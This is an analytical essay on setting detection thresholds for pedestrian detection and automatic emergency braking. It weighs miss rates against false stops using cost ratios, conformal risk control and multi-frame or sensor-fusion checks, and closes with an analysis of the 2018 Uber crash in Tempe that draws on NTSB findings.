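Emergency braking has a worse record. NHTSA received 1,294 complaints about false activations in Honda's CR-V and Accord, of which 31 alleged a crash and 50 an injury. Carrier Management (2024), an insurance trade publication, gives larger totals for the same investigation, with 2,876 complaints, 47 crashes and 93 injury incidents. NHTSA lists 475 incidents, 3 crashes and 8 injuries for Honda's Insight and Passport. Hyundai recalled 421,078 vehicles in 2026 because their brakes could activate too early. According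 to Fox Business' *Hyundai recalls over 421,000 vehicles to fix software bug causing unexpected braking* (2026), the company had received 376 reports, including four in which a vehicle following closely hit the Hyundai.

| Vehicles | What the total counts | Total | Crashes | Crashes per 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cruise driverless cars | Hard-braking events | 7,632 | 10 | 1.3 |
| Tesla Model 3 and Y | Vehicles with reports | 25,900 | 0 | 0 |
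| Honda CR-V and Accord | Complaints | 2,876 | 47 | 16 |
| Honda Insight and Passport | Reported incidents | 475 | 3 | 6 |
| Hyundai, four 2025–2026 models | Reports | 376 | 4 | 11 |

These rates aren't comparable. Few drivers report a harmless jolt to a regulator, but a driver who has crashed has a strong reason to, so the Honda and Hyundai rates are probably far higher than the risk per false stop. Only the Cruise figure is based on braking events, but NHTSA counted those events by how hard the car braked, so they include justified stops.

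With those reservations, Cruise's figures suggest about one crash per 760 hard stops and one injury per 1,900. The injury rate is based on only four injuries, so even allowing only for chance, the true rate could be anywhere between about one in 750 and one in 7,000. Tesla's record suggests that a partial loss of speed, which the driver can override, is much safer than a hard stop. Honda's case included 93 injury incidents but only 47 crashes, so braking seems to have hurt some people without a collision.

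### Speed, distance and following traffic

λ is the harm that braking would prevent, divided by the cost of braking for nothing. Both change from moment to moment, so a single λ for every situation can only be a compromise. Elkan makes this point with credit cards. Refusing an honest payment annoys the customer by about the same amount whatever its size, but approving a fraudulent one costs the bank the full sum. With the values in his example, the bank should refuse a $100 payment when the chance of fraud exceeds about 15%, and a $10,000 payment when it exceeds about 2%.

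Both errors do more harm at higher speed, because a faster car injures a pedestrian more severely and is more dangerous to stop suddenly in fast traffic. Carmakers have often put avoiding false alarms first. *Vision Zero* (2019) explains that they tuned automatic emergency braking (AEB) for extremely few false alarms, accepted more misses as a result, and switched the system on only at low speeds because false braking is much more dangerous at high speed. This makes sense on a motorway, where pedestrians are very rare, but less sense on a fast rural road with people walking along the edge, where a person is more likely to be present and there may be no car behind.

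When a possible person is far away, the car can carry on for another half second with little added risk, because it can still stop later and will have a better view by then. *Benefit evaluation of V2X-enhanced braking in view obstructed crossing use cases* (2025) simulated cars that exchange their positions by radio at crossings where buildings or other obstacles block the view. Braking 1.5 seconds before the predicted impact still avoided about 99% of crashes, with a lower risk of false braking than braking at 2 seconds. When the person is only a few metres away, braking may no longer prevent much. λ is therefore highest, and the threshold should be lowest, around the last moment when braking still works.

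Traffic behind the car mainly affects how much harm a false alarm does. On an empty road, braking for nothing may delay the car by a few seconds, but with a motorcyclist close behind it could kill someone. In highway simulations, *Failure Analysis of Safety Controllers in Autonomous Vehicles Under Object-Based LiDAR Attacks* (2025) found that the time gap between vehicles fell below 1.2 seconds after false braking in 38.7% of the affected runs, which leaves a distracted driver very little time to react. A car with rear sensors could estimate this risk and raise its threshold when someone is following closely. The drawback is that a pedestrian would then get less protection because of how a stranger was driving.

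Ceccarelli and Montecchi (2024), in *Object criticality for safer navigation*, tested a way of making the threshold depend on danger. They gave each box a criticality score based on its distance, whether it was on a collision course and how soon it would collide. They then compared the path that planning software chose using the detector's boxes with the path it chose using the true objects. In one experiment they kept every highly critical box, however low its confidence score. With a detector called REG, the average difference between the paths rose from 79.0 to at least 81.4, because the planner swerved or slowed for many objects that didn't exist. But in one scene, the method kept a bus that the ordinary threshold of 0.55 had discarded. The results come from only ten 20-second recordings, and a path close to the ideal one is not necessarily safe. Still, they suggest that λ should rise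 for nearby objects without becoming infinite. Ceccarelli and Montecchi proposed combining the confidence and criticality scores in that way but had not yet tested it.

### Trading lives against nuisance

Many people would reject this calculation because they think no number of annoyed passengers could justify letting someone die. Some moral philosophers defend this view by comparing people one at a time. The pedestrian could lose her life and each passenger only a few seconds, so no passenger has a complaint as serious as hers, however many passengers there are. It also matters that the passengers get the smoother ride while the pedestrian, who never agreed to the arrangement, bears the risk.

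If the scores are calibrated, any threshold t above zero implies a value for λ, the cost of a miss relative to a false alarm, given by λ = (1 − t)/t. A threshold of 0.5 therefore treats a miss as exactly as bad as a false alarm. Taylor and colleagues give 0.25 as the default in Ultralytics, a widely used detection package, which would imply that a miss is three times as bad. Only a threshold of zero avoids weighing one error against the other, and a robot with that threshold would brake for every shape and hardly move.

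Developers often choose a λ without noticing when they tune their detectors to the F1 score, which gives equal weight to precision and to the share of real objects found. Taylor and colleagues calculate that this implies a λ of about 1.8 for their detector. Even the F2 score, which favours finding objects, implies only about 6.2. Perversely, the λ implied by F1 falls towards 1 as the detector improves. Intel's lidar test allows a similar calculation without calibrated scores. Choosing a threshold of 0.5 over 0.3 in that test makes sense only if one would not accept even a single false alarm to avoid a miss, a ratio few engineers would defend for pedestrians.

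Some developers deliberately choose a threshold that doesn't maximize F1. *Radar Guided Camera Verification for Automatic Emergency Braking* (2026) describes a camera check on obstacles reported by radar. F1 was highest at thresholds between 0.05 and 0.08, but the developers chose 0.025, at which the check confirmed 99.4% of real obstacles. The trade-off was low precision after dark, when only 27% of its confirmations were correct.

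The reply shows only that a trade takes place, not that every trade is acceptable or that whoever set the threshold weighed the costs. An engineer might instead limit the share of people the detector may miss, using a method such as conformal risk control, and λ would then follow from that limit. Someone who objects to trading lives for convenience can accept that the threshold must be above zero and still insist on the lowest one at which the robot can do its job. This is reasonable for a factory arm, where a false stop mostly means lost production.

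The objection to trading lives for nuisance is much weaker when false alarms injure people, because there are then injuries on both sides. Suppose we count only injuries. At Cruise's rate of one injury per 1,900 hard stops, the 9,999 false stops in the earlier example would injure about five people, while braking would protect 99, so braking is clearly right. But if the chance of a person were below about 0.05%, we would expect the stops to injure more people than they protected. So even someone who gives no weight to delay or annoyance needs a threshold above zero. The right threshold is probably lower than 0.05%, because a collision from behind usually does less harm than running someone over.

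Governments already put a money value on small risks of death. If 100,000 people would each pay $100 to reduce their own risk of death by 1 in 100,000, together they would pay $10 million to prevent one expected death. Economists call that $10 million the value of a statistical life. Transport departments use such values to make decisions such as whether a safer junction is worth building, and the same values could be used to set λ. The figures below are invented, except for the injury rate in the first column, which is close to Cruise's.

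| | City street | Motorway, lorry close behind |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that an unbraked impact kills | 1 in 10 | almost certain |
| Expected harm of hitting a person | $1 million | $10 million |
| Chance that a false stop injures someone | 1 in 2,000 | 1 in 50 |
| Value of that injury | $200,000 | $1 million |
| Expected harm of a false stop | $100 | $20,000 |
| λ | about 10,000 | about 500 |
| Threshold | 0.01% | 0.2% |

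Both thresholds are far below the 25% or 50% that developers often use, although developers apply those cutoffs to raw scores, which aren't probabilities, so the comparison isn't direct. An official value would at least make λ public and stop a manufacturer from quietly choosing a low one. But official values come from what people will pay to reduce risks to themselves, and here the pedestrian would bear a risk for other people's benefit. Countries also use different values, so a car might have to change its threshold at a border. Whether a regulator, a manufacturer or the people at risk should choose λ is a political question that the method can't settle.

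The value assigned to a life affects the threshold less on the road than in a factory. In both columns, almost the whole cost of a false stop is injury, which officials usually value as a fraction of a life, so doubling the value of a life would roughly double both costs and leave λ nearly unchanged. The road threshold depends much more on how often false stops injure people, and the Cruise data leave that rate uncertain by a factor of nearly ten. In a factory, where a false stop loses production time rather than causing injury, doubling the value of a life would double λ and roughly halve the threshold.

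## Setting the threshold from a maximum miss rate

People who can't agree on how many false stops are worth one injury might still agree on how often a robot may overlook someone. They can then set a maximum miss rate, α, which is the largest share of people or objects that the detector may miss, and accept the false alarms that result. This replaces the rule that a robot brakes when the probability of a person is at least 1/(1 + λ). It also works with uncalibrated scores, because only their order matters.

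### Capping the worse error

The idea of setting a maximum miss rate comes from statistical testing. *Econometrics For Decision Making* (2019) explains that the tests Neyman and Pearson published in 1928 and 1933 treat the two possible errors unequally. The user caps the probability of one error, by convention at 5%, and then looks for a test that makes the other error least often.

For a detector, the capped error is the miss. Raising the threshold never adds false alarms, so the best choice is the highest threshold that keeps the miss rate within the limit. *Imbalanced classification* (2020) points out that a cost ratio, by contrast, doesn't hold the worse error below any stated level. But a cap on misses doesn't limit the other error, and *Neyman-Pearson Classification with Indecisions* (2026) warns that it can become large. That paper proposes leaving some cases undecided, which makes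 it possible to cap both errors among the rest. A person in an undecided case doesn't count as missed, so this approach protects people only if the robot behaves cautiously while undecided.

Choosing the threshold at which the detector misses 5% of a labelled sample of people does not ensure that its true miss rate is at most 5%. Tong, Feng and Li (2016), in *Neyman-Pearson (NP) Classification Algorithms and NP Receiver Operating Characteristics (NP-ROC)*, tested this approach on 1,000 simulated datasets. The true error rate was above 5% about half the time, because a sample is as likely to be easier to classify than the population it came from as it is to be harder. Nobody can observe the true error rate, so the most one can ask is that it stays under the limit with high probability (*Neyman-Pearson classification, convexity and stochastic constraints*, 2011).

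Tong and colleagues' solution is to leave a safety margin. Suppose a threshold misses m of n labelled people whom the engineers did not use in training. Then

chance that the true miss rate exceeds α ≤ Σ (n choose j) × αʲ × (1 − α)ⁿ⁻ʲ, summed from j = 0 to m

The right-hand side is the chance that a detector with a true miss rate of α would miss m or fewer people by luck. The team uses the highest threshold that keeps this chance below, say, 5%. If α is also 5% and there are 100 labelled people, the detector may miss at most one.

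### Conformal risk control

Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2022), in *Conformal Risk Control*, offer a weaker guarantee that needs a smaller margin. The team collects n labelled images, known as the calibration set, that played no part in training. For each image i and threshold t, it works out Lᵢ(t), the share of the people in the image that the detector misses. It then uses the highest threshold for which

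(L₁(t) + L₂(t) + … + Lₙ(t) + 1) / (n + 1) ≤ α

The table shows an invented calculation with 99 images and a budget of 20%.

| Threshold | Sum of the 99 miss shares | Average | (Sum + 1) / 100 | Within budget? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 31.0 | 31.3% | 32.0% | no |
| 0.4 | 24.0 | 24.2% | 25.0% | no |
| 0.3 | 19.6 | 19.8% | 20.6% | no |
| 0.2 | 15.0 | 15.2% | 16.0% | yes |

The team would choose 0.2, or search for a slightly higher threshold between 0.2 and 0.3. At 0.3 the detector missed less than 20% on average, but the added 1 takes the average above the limit. The 1 represents the next image the robot will see, assuming the worst case, that the detector misses everyone in it. If the average over all 100 images is at most 20% with that 1 included, and the new image is equally likely to be any of the 100, its expected miss share is at most 20%. Under mild conditions the expected share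 is also at least α − 2/(n + 1), or 18% here, so the method isn't much stricter than it needs to be.

If the miss rate exceeds the maximum even at the lowest threshold, the procedure still returns that threshold, but without any guarantee. A team that automates the calculation has to check for this case.

The guarantee holds on average over possible calibration sets as well as new images. Angelopoulos and colleagues set a threshold for a program that marks growths in images of the gut, with a limit of 10% on missed pixels. They repeated the calibration on 1,000 random splits of the data. The miss rate averaged 9.87%, with a standard deviation of 1.14 points, so a rate of 11% in a single split was not unusual.

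The next table shows how many people in the labelled sample the detector could miss under each method when the maximum miss rate is 5%. The figures for conformal risk control are calculated as if each person were in a separate image.

| Method | Of 100 people | Of 1,000 people | Guarantee |
|---|---|---|---|
| Match the budget exactly | 5 | 50 | none |
| Conformal risk control | 4 | 49 | miss rate at most 5% on average |
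| Tong and colleagues | 1 | 38 | 95% confidence that the miss rate is at most 5% |

If a manufacturer calibrates a detector once and copies the threshold to every car, an unlucky calibration sample can raise the miss rate across the whole fleet. A guarantee that holds only on average over possible calibrations does little to protect pedestrians in that case. Tong and colleagues' guarantee suits this situation better, although meeting it means more false alarms.

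### A 20% budget in bad weather

The weather tests by Taylor and colleagues described earlier used conformal risk control with a maximum miss rate of 20%. For bad weather, they used 889 cleanly labelled images from DAWN, a collection of real traffic photographs: 256 in fog, 243 in sand, 203 in snow and 187 in rain. They repeatedly split these into random halves, set the threshold on one half and counted misses on the other. The night-time images came from BDD100K. In the table, "shared threshold" means a single threshold for all weather in the DAWN rows, and a threshold set on clear-day images in the BDD100K rows.

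| Images | Missed with a shared threshold | Missed with separate thresholds | False alarms per image with separate thresholds |
|---|---|---|---|
| DAWN | 25.1% in fog | 18.8–19.4% | 1.6–6.2 |
| BDD100K at night | 28–36% | within 20% | 43–117 |

The single threshold exceeded the allowed miss rate in fog in 98% of 200 splits, so the failure was not due to one unusual split. Separate thresholds fixed the problem in both tests, but with very different numbers of false alarms. No car could react to 117 false boxes in every image, even if some are badly placed boxes on real cars, which also count as false alarms here.

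This is probably partly because the maximum miss rate was close to the detector's limit. Even at a threshold of 0.001, the detector missed 11% to 18% of the objects. No threshold can bring the miss rate below that share, and lowering it the last few percentage points toward that limit adds many false alarms. Intel's lidar test showed the same effect at a lower miss rate. Tightening the maximum there from 1% to 0.6% would have raised the number of false alarms per extra object found about elevenfold.

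The number of false alarms at a given maximum miss rate also depends on what counts as an object. Taylor and colleagues cite a study of lung scans with a maximum miss rate of 10%. Meeting that limit meant accepting 2.25 false alarms per scan when the study counted only growths that at least three readers had marked, but 118 in a set with less agreement between readers. False alarms could rise similarly in pedestrian detection if a team decides to count people who are barely visible behind a parked van.

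The car also has to identify the weather. Taylor and colleagues tried to do this from the camera alone, but their estimators did not isolate fog. A car could avoid the problem by always using the lowest threshold, but it would then have the worst condition's false alarms on clear days too.

A fixed cost ratio, λ, leads to a different conclusion from the same data. Taylor and colleagues found that setting a separate threshold for each kind of weather kept the total cost, λ × misses + false alarms, between 0.98 and 1.03 times that of a single threshold. A miss budget requires the detector to find 80% of objects at night, however many false alarms that takes. A fixed λ limits the number of false alarms accepted per extra object found, so more objects go undetected at night. Someone who prefers the budget should therefore be willing to say either that people deserve the same protection in the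 dark, almost regardless of the number of false alarms, or that the robot should not operate in conditions that would produce too many.

Taylor and colleagues plan to combine the two approaches but have not yet reported results. For each condition, conformal risk control would find the smallest λ that meets the miss budget. The car would then use the higher of that λ and the one its user had chosen, so the budget would set a minimum level of protection.

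The completed tests count vehicles, two-wheelers and people together, so the overall miss rate can be far lower than the miss rate for people. If 90% of the objects were vehicles and the detector missed 12% of those, it could miss 85% of the people and still miss only about 19% overall. Setting a maximum miss rate for people therefore requires calibrating on people alone.

### Counting boxes or finding people

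Taylor and colleagues took the first step of their method from *Conformal Object Detection by Sequential Risk Control* (Andéol, Mossina and colleagues, 2025), but changed what that step counts. The original method first chooses the confidence threshold, then a margin by which to enlarge each box, and finally a list of possible labels for each box, such as "pedestrian, cyclist". Each step has its own error budget.

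In the first step, the two measures of error that Andéol and colleagues tested only compare the number of boxes with the number of objects. One counts an image as a failure if the detector keeps fewer boxes than there are objects, and the other measures the shortfall. If a street scene contains three pedestrians and the detector draws three boxes on signposts, both measures record no error. Taylor and colleagues instead required a box that overlaps the object and has the right general type.

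Andéol and colleagues set thresholds on 2,500 photographs from COCO and tested them on another 2,500. With an error limit of 2% for the first step, the detector DETR kept 26.4 boxes per image under the first measure and fell short in 1.9% of images. Under the second measure, it kept 18.9 boxes per image, with an average shortfall of 1.8%. Taylor and colleagues repeated part of the study with YOLOv8x and kept 11.5 boxes per image, close to the original 11.7. Their margins were much smaller, probably because the official code misplaces YOLOv8x's boxes when it processes several images at once.

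The second step can make up for a misplaced box, but only by enlarging the boxes. Some settings that Andéol and colleagues tried produced boxes as large as the whole image, which contain the pedestrian but don't help a car decide where to steer.

The third step could be more useful for protective rules. A robot could slow down whenever "person" is on the list of possible labels, even if "cart" is more likely. This works only if the lists are short. At a 5% budget, they averaged about one label with the best settings but 44 with another way of pairing boxes and objects, which would make a robot treat a large share of objects as possible people.

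None of the three steps limits false alarms. The method requires an error that never rises as the threshold is lowered. This holds for misses but not for precision, because each extra box may be right or wrong. The team must also fix its budgets before looking at the calibration data. If it tries several budgets and keeps the one with a tolerable number of false alarms, the guarantee no longer holds.

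### A limit for the nearest pedestrians

At a 2022 workshop, Feifel and colleagues proposed a much stricter maximum miss rate, but only for pedestrians they call safety-critical, meaning those in clear view and within emergency stopping distance. Their upper bound on the threshold is the value at which the detector misses the fewest of these people, ideally none, because at any lower threshold it finds the same people and perhaps others.

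The method avoids raising false alarms just to detect someone far away on the pavement. In the test described earlier, however, even the best detector produced a ghost detection in about every second image at its upper bound, so a maximum miss rate close to zero still causes many false alarms.

The threshold depends on which people the maximum miss rate covers. For a car travelling at 30 km/h, Feifel and colleagues add 12 metres of braking on a slippery road, 4 metres travelled while the computer processes the image, and 6 metres for the car's front and a safety gap, for a total of 22 metres. The same formula gives 45 metres at 50 km/h, so the limit must cover more people when the car drives faster.

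The limit on misses uses a pedestrian's height in the image in place of measured distance. A pedestrian 1.7 metres tall at 22 metres fills about 190 pixels from head to foot, and the limit excludes anyone who appears shorter than that, treating them as being in the background. A child 1.1 metres tall reaches 190 pixels only within about 14 metres, so between 14 and 22 metres the limit covers an adult but not the child. It also excludes people partly hidden by parked cars or other pedestrians, although someone stepping out from behind a van gives the car the least time to react. Measuring distance would fix the problem with children, but hidden people would need a separate limit.

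### What an average can hide

Conformal risk control usually averages over images rather than people. Suppose a detector finds the only pedestrian in each of 90 images but misses half of the 20 people in each of 10 others. The average share missed per image is 5%, but the detector has missed 100 of 290 people, or 34%. Andéol and colleagues note that a team can instead treat each object as a separate case, but they prefer whole images because the measure can then reflect how objects in a scene affect each other. They also count the share missed as zero in an image without objects. If half the calibration images show empty roads, a 20% limit on the average allows the detector to miss an average of 40% of the objects per image in the other half.

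The miss rate per image doesn't measure how often a detector misses someone for a whole encounter. A detector with a 20% miss rate per image could miss each pedestrian in one image out of five, which a car can usually make up for in the next image. It could also find four pedestrians in every image and never detect the fifth, and it would still meet the same maximum miss rate.

The average miss rate can also be low even if the detector often misses one group, such as children. According to Andéol and colleagues, no method can guarantee the miss rate for each individual image without further assumptions. Angelopoulos and colleagues show how to protect several groups at once if the team can label them. The team calculates a threshold for each group and uses the lowest one for everybody, which keeps each group's expected miss rate at or below its maximum. But a 1% maximum for wheelchair users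 requires at least 99 labelled images of them, and with only 99, the threshold must be low enough that the detector misses nobody in those images.

All these guarantees assume that the robot will see the same mix of images as the team used for calibration. Angelopoulos and colleagues give a bound for when this is false:

expected miss share ≤ α + the sum of the n distances between each calibration image's conditions and the new conditions

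The distance is 0 if two sets of conditions produce the same images equally often, and 1 if they have no images in common. With 100 calibration images and a distance of 0.01 for each, the distances add up to 1, so the bound for a maximum miss rate of 20% is 120%, which rules out no miss rate at all. Collecting more images in the old conditions makes the bound looser. The bound describes the worst case, and the real miss rate may hardly change, but the mathematics is no reason to expect that.

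If a team knows how the mix of images will change, it can correct for the change by giving more weight to the images that will become more common. A team preparing for a foggier city needs at least a few foggy images to do this.

### How many encounters prove a miss rate

Suppose a manufacturer claims that its robot misses fewer than one person in a million, and tests the claim by counting misses over many encounters with people. If the true miss rate is p, the chance of no misses in n independent encounters is (1 − p)ⁿ, which is about e⁻ⁿᵖ when p is small. This falls to 5% when np is about 3, so after n encounters without a miss, the manufacturer can say with 95% confidence that the miss rate is below about 3/n. A single miss raises the bound to about 4.7/n.

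| Claimed miss rate is below | Encounters needed with no miss | Encounters needed with one miss |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 300 | 470 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | 4,700 |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 3 million | 4.7 million |

Conformal risk control has the same problem. Its guarantee is weaker, but because of the 1 added in its formula, guaranteeing a miss rate of at most one in a million still requires at least 999,999 calibration images without a miss.

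Most published tests are far too small to support such claims. If a detector finds all 348 of Feifel and colleagues' safety-critical pedestrians, we can conclude at best that its miss rate is below about 0.9%. This bound still holds if the threshold is chosen on the same 348 people, because Tong and colleagues' formula gives the same (1 − α)ⁿ when the threshold is just low enough to include everyone. But Feifel and colleagues also used these images to choose which version of each detector to keep, so the result probably makes the detectors look slightly better than they are.

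Video makes it easy to overstate n. If a car records 20 images a second and each pedestrian stays in view for five seconds, three million images contain only 30,000 encounters. With no misses, those encounters support a maximum miss rate of one in 10,000, which is a hundred times higher than if each image counted separately. Even 30,000 may be too high a value for n if all the encounters took place in one city in summer, because none would include a winter coat that confuses the detector.

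A robot that stops for everything would pass this test, so the result means little unless the manufacturer also reports the false alarms at the same threshold. The three million encounters are also evidence only for the detector that was tested. Retraining the same design can greatly change the best threshold, so a manufacturer can't simply reuse the result afterward. Even at a miss rate of one in a million, a fleet of cars that meets ten million pedestrians a day will miss about ten of them.

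## What happens between the score and the brake

When a detection scores above the threshold, other software usually checks whether the object appears again in the next images, whether a second sensor also detects it, whether it is heading into the robot's path, and whether the braking required is within set limits before the robot brakes. Each check removes some false alarms but can also keep the robot from braking for a real person. The robot's effective threshold is therefore the detector's threshold combined with these checks.

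Suppose a car's detector finds 99% of the pedestrians who step into the road ahead. The tracking software confirms 95% of those, the prediction software places 90% of the confirmed ones in the car's path, and the braking software acts on 95% of those. The car then brakes for 0.99 × 0.95 × 0.90 × 0.95, or about 80%, of the pedestrians. If engineers lower the detection threshold until the detector finds 99.9%, the car still brakes for only about 81%. The figures are invented, but the same arithmetic applies to any such chain, so capping the detector's miss rate doesn't cap how often the car fails to brake.

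### Waiting for several frames

A reflection can look like a person for a tenth of a second and then vanish. To keep the robot from braking for it, engineers can make the robot wait until the detector has found the same object in several successive frames (camera images or lidar scans).

Suppose a detector finds a person in 80% of frames and raises a false alarm in 5% of them. If errors in different frames are independent, the chance of finding the person three times in a row is 0.8³, or about 51%, and the chance of three false alarms in a row is 0.05³, or 0.0125%. Engineers can also choose a less strict rule than three detections in a row.

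| Rule over three frames | Chance of confirming a person | Chance of confirming a false alarm |
|---|---|---|
| At least one detection | 99.2% | 14.3% |
| At least two detections | 89.6% | 0.7% |
| Three detections | 51.2% | 0.0125% |

At 10 frames a second, a car that reacted to every detection would have about 1,800 false alarms an hour. If it waited for three detections in a row, it would have about four. Requiring two detections in three frames gives both fewer false alarms and fewer missed people than relying on a single frame, because it uses more information.

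Requiring three in a row mainly adds delay, since the count can start again for the other 49% of people. The third frame comes 0.2 seconds after the first, and a car travelling at 20 m/s covers 4 metres in that time. The average delay is longer because the detector misses one frame in five. It needs 4.8 frames on average to find someone three times in a row, compared with 1.25 to find them once, and the car travels about 7 metres in the extra time. About 4% of people would still be unconfirmed after a second.

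In practice, errors in successive frames are correlated. A signpost that looks like a person in one frame will probably look like one in the next, and someone in a dark coat against a dark hedge stays hard to see. If the detector always made the same decision about the same object, waiting would not remove any false alarms or cause it to miss more people, but the robot would still travel 4 metres during the wait.

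Most detectors will fall somewhere in between. Suppose a false alarm has a 60% chance of recurring in the next frame and a correct detection has a 95% chance. Requiring three detections in a row then confirms 72% of people and 1.8% of false alarms. False alarms fall to about a third of the single-frame rate, whereas the calculation that assumed independent frames gave a four-hundredth. A team has to test on recorded sequences to find out how much waiting helps.

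Waiting for a detection to repeat over several frames before braking can remove some of the false alarms that a lower detection threshold adds. Two robots with the same threshold of 0.5 may therefore protect people very differently if one brakes after a single frame and the other after three.

### Agreement between sensors

Suppose a camera and a radar each find 90% of people and each raise a false alarm 5% of the time. If their errors are independent and the car brakes only when both agree, it finds 81% of people and has a false-alarm rate of 0.25%. Braking when either one reports a person raises those figures to 99% and about 10%. Requiring agreement works best against errors that affect only one sensor, such as a false radar detection caused by a metal plate, but it misses people whom only one sensor can detect, such as a pedestrian in the dark.

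Requiring sensors to agree can also delay braking until the one with the shorter range detects the person. When an Uber test car hit a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona, in 2018, its radar had first detected her at about 107 metres, according to the US National Transportation Safety Board's final report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019). Volvo, which built the car, later simulated how its own emergency brake would have responded. The simulation counted her as detected only when she was both within range of the radar and in view of the camera, at 50 metres. At the car's speed, the difference is about three seconds.

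Uber's driving system did not require its sensors to agree. The NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report* describes a priority scheme that favoured some tracking methods over others and also depended on how recent an observation was. Such a scheme avoids waiting for the slowest sensor, but it can replace a label with a newer but less accurate one.

### Tracking and path prediction

Tracking software links boxes from successive frames into a single object and works out its speed and direction from its earlier positions (its tracking history). Prediction software then estimates where the object will go. This prevents many needless stops, because a car doesn't have to brake for everyone walking along the pavement. But it can fail to protect someone who does something the software doesn't expect, or whose track the software has lost.

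In Uber's system, an object's predicted path depended heavily on its label. The system assigned a vehicle in a traffic lane the goal of following that lane, and could do the same for a bicycle. It assigned no goal to a pedestrian away from a crosswalk. It could still predict from the pedestrian's speed that they would cross, but only if it kept labelling them as a pedestrian. Unknown objects, labelled "other", had no goal either. The system treated them as stationary and ignored them unless they were directly in the car's path.

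Whenever an object's label changed, the system stopped using that object's tracking history. An object whose label switched between "vehicle" and "other" could therefore be in plain view of the sensors for several seconds without the system detecting that it was moving.

### Delays and limits on braking

Uber also restricted what the car could do once it had predicted a collision. According to the NTSB, the system defined an emergency as one where avoiding a collision required braking harder than 7 m/s² or changing the braking faster than 5 m/s³ (jerk). In an emergency, the system withheld braking for one second, which Uber called "action suppression". During that second, the system checked the hazard and looked for another path, and the human operator had a chance to take over.

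If the danger remained after the second was up, the car braked as hard as its limits allowed, but only if that would avoid the collision completely. Otherwise it sounded an alarm and slowed down gradually. The car therefore braked less hard when it could no longer avoid a pedestrian than when it still could, even though a slower impact might have saved her life.

Uber told NTSB that it introduced action suppression because it feared false alarms would cause extreme manoeuvres. The fear had some basis, since Uber's test cars had been in 37 earlier crashes and incidents while driving themselves, and in 25 of them another vehicle hit the test car from behind. NTSB does not say how many of those 25 followed needless braking.

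The delay removes any false alarm that disappears within a second. But at 45 mph, the vehicle travels about 20 metres during the delay, five times as far as under the three-frame rule above.

### The crash in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, Elaine Herzberg, aged 49, was pushing a bicycle across a wide road in Tempe, about 115 metres from the nearest crosswalk. A Volvo XC90 controlled by Uber's experimental driving system was approaching in the right-hand lane at about 45 mph, the speed limit. An operator sat in the driver's seat to watch the road and take over in an emergency. The road was dry, the street lights were on, and nothing blocked the view. The car hit Herzberg at 39 mph and killed her.

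The table follows NTSB's timeline from the car's own records.

| Seconds before impact | Label | Predicted path or action |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle (from radar) | No path; not in the car's way |
| 5.2 | Other (from lidar) | Standing still |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Standing still |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Moving along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Switches between vehicle and other | Switches between standing still and moving along the next lane |
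| 2.6 | Bicycle | Standing still |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Moving along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Other | Standing still, partly in the car's lane; car plans to steer around it |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's path; action suppression begins |
| 0.2 | Bicycle | Suppression ends; alarm sounds and car plans to slow gradually |
| 0.02 | – | Operator takes the steering wheel |

The NTSB's preliminary report had given slightly different times, with the first detection about six seconds before impact and the recognition of an emergency at 1.3 seconds (Fortune, 2018).

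Herzberg was walking across the road towards the car's lane, but until 1.5 seconds before impact the system misjudged her movement. After each change of label it had no tracking history, so it assumed she was standing still. When a label lasted, it assumed she was moving along the neighbouring lane, as a car or bicycle there normally would. The radar had estimated her speed 5.6 seconds before impact, but when the lidar detected her 0.4 seconds later, the system treated her as a new object whose speed it couldn't determine. At 1.5 seconds it planned to pass her on the right, the direction she was walking in.

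The recorded speeds imply that the car had about 22 metres left when action suppression began. To stop in that distance, it would have had to brake at about 8.4 m/s², which is above Uber's limit of 7 m/s² but below the roughly 9 m/s² that police measured as possible for that car on that road. With full braking from that moment, the car might have stopped just in time, but more likely it would have hit the pedestrian at low speed, since brakes take a moment to build up force.

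Removing only the one-second delay would have helped much less. With jerk limited to 5 m/s³, the car needed 1.4 seconds to reach its maximum braking, and it had only 1.2. A rough calculation gives an impact at about 35 mph instead of 39. With the limit of 20 m/s³ that Uber adopted after the crash, and the same maximum braking, the impact speed would have been about 23 mph, so the jerk limit made more difference than the delay.

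### The operator and Volvo's brake

Uber relied mainly on the operator for protection in an emergency. She was streaming a television show on her phone and looked down towards it for about a third of the time the car was moving. She looked down about six seconds before the impact and looked up about one second before it. The NTSB estimates that an attentive operator would have had two to four seconds to see Herzberg and begin to respond.

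The system did little to bring her attention back. According to the NTSB, it gave no alert when action suppression began, although IEEE Spectrum's *NTSB Investigation Into Deadly Uber Self-Driving Car Crash Reveals Lax Attitude* reports that it did. The alarm came 0.2 seconds before impact. About five months earlier, Uber had removed the second operator from its test cars, so nobody else in the car was watching the road.

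Volvo's own automatic emergency brake could have provided a second protection, but it switched off whenever Uber's system was driving. Volvo and Uber considered the two systems incompatible because their radars used the same frequencies and the brake module had no way to prioritize one system's commands if both sent them.

In Volvo's simulation, its brake would have acted 1.4 seconds before the original impact. The car avoided Herzberg in 17 of 20 versions of her movement, often because slowing down gave her time to walk clear, and hit her at under 10 mph in the other three. The simulation assumed perfectly working sensors, which makes the brake look more effective. The NTSB also gives 43 mph as the highest speed at which the brake could respond to pedestrians, almost exactly the speed the car was travelling. But when Thatcham Research, a British research organisation, repeated the crash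 on a closed course with a dummy pushing a bicycle, the standard Volvo either avoided the dummy or slowed considerably before hitting it.

NTSB concluded that the probable cause was the operator's failure to monitor the road and the driving system because her phone distracted her. It listed several contributing factors:

- Uber's inadequate risk assessment, poor oversight of operators and lack of measures against automation complacency, the tendency to stop watching a machine that rarely fails
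- Herzberg's crossing outside a crosswalk while impaired by drugs
- Arizona's insufficient oversight of automated vehicle testing.

NTSB did not include action suppression in the probable cause, but it found separately that not braking when a crash was unavoidable had increased the risk. The operator and the design can both be blamed, because Uber justified holding back the brakes by relying on a human to step in, and NTSB notes that research has consistently found people to be very poor at monitoring automation for failures.

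### Would a lower threshold have saved Elaine Herzberg?

A lower threshold for the label "pedestrian" would probably not have saved her on its own. The sensors detected her 5.6 seconds before impact, so the system did not miss her in the usual sense. The NTSB's timeline lists labels but no confidence scores, so we don't know whether "pedestrian" ever scored just below the label the system chose.

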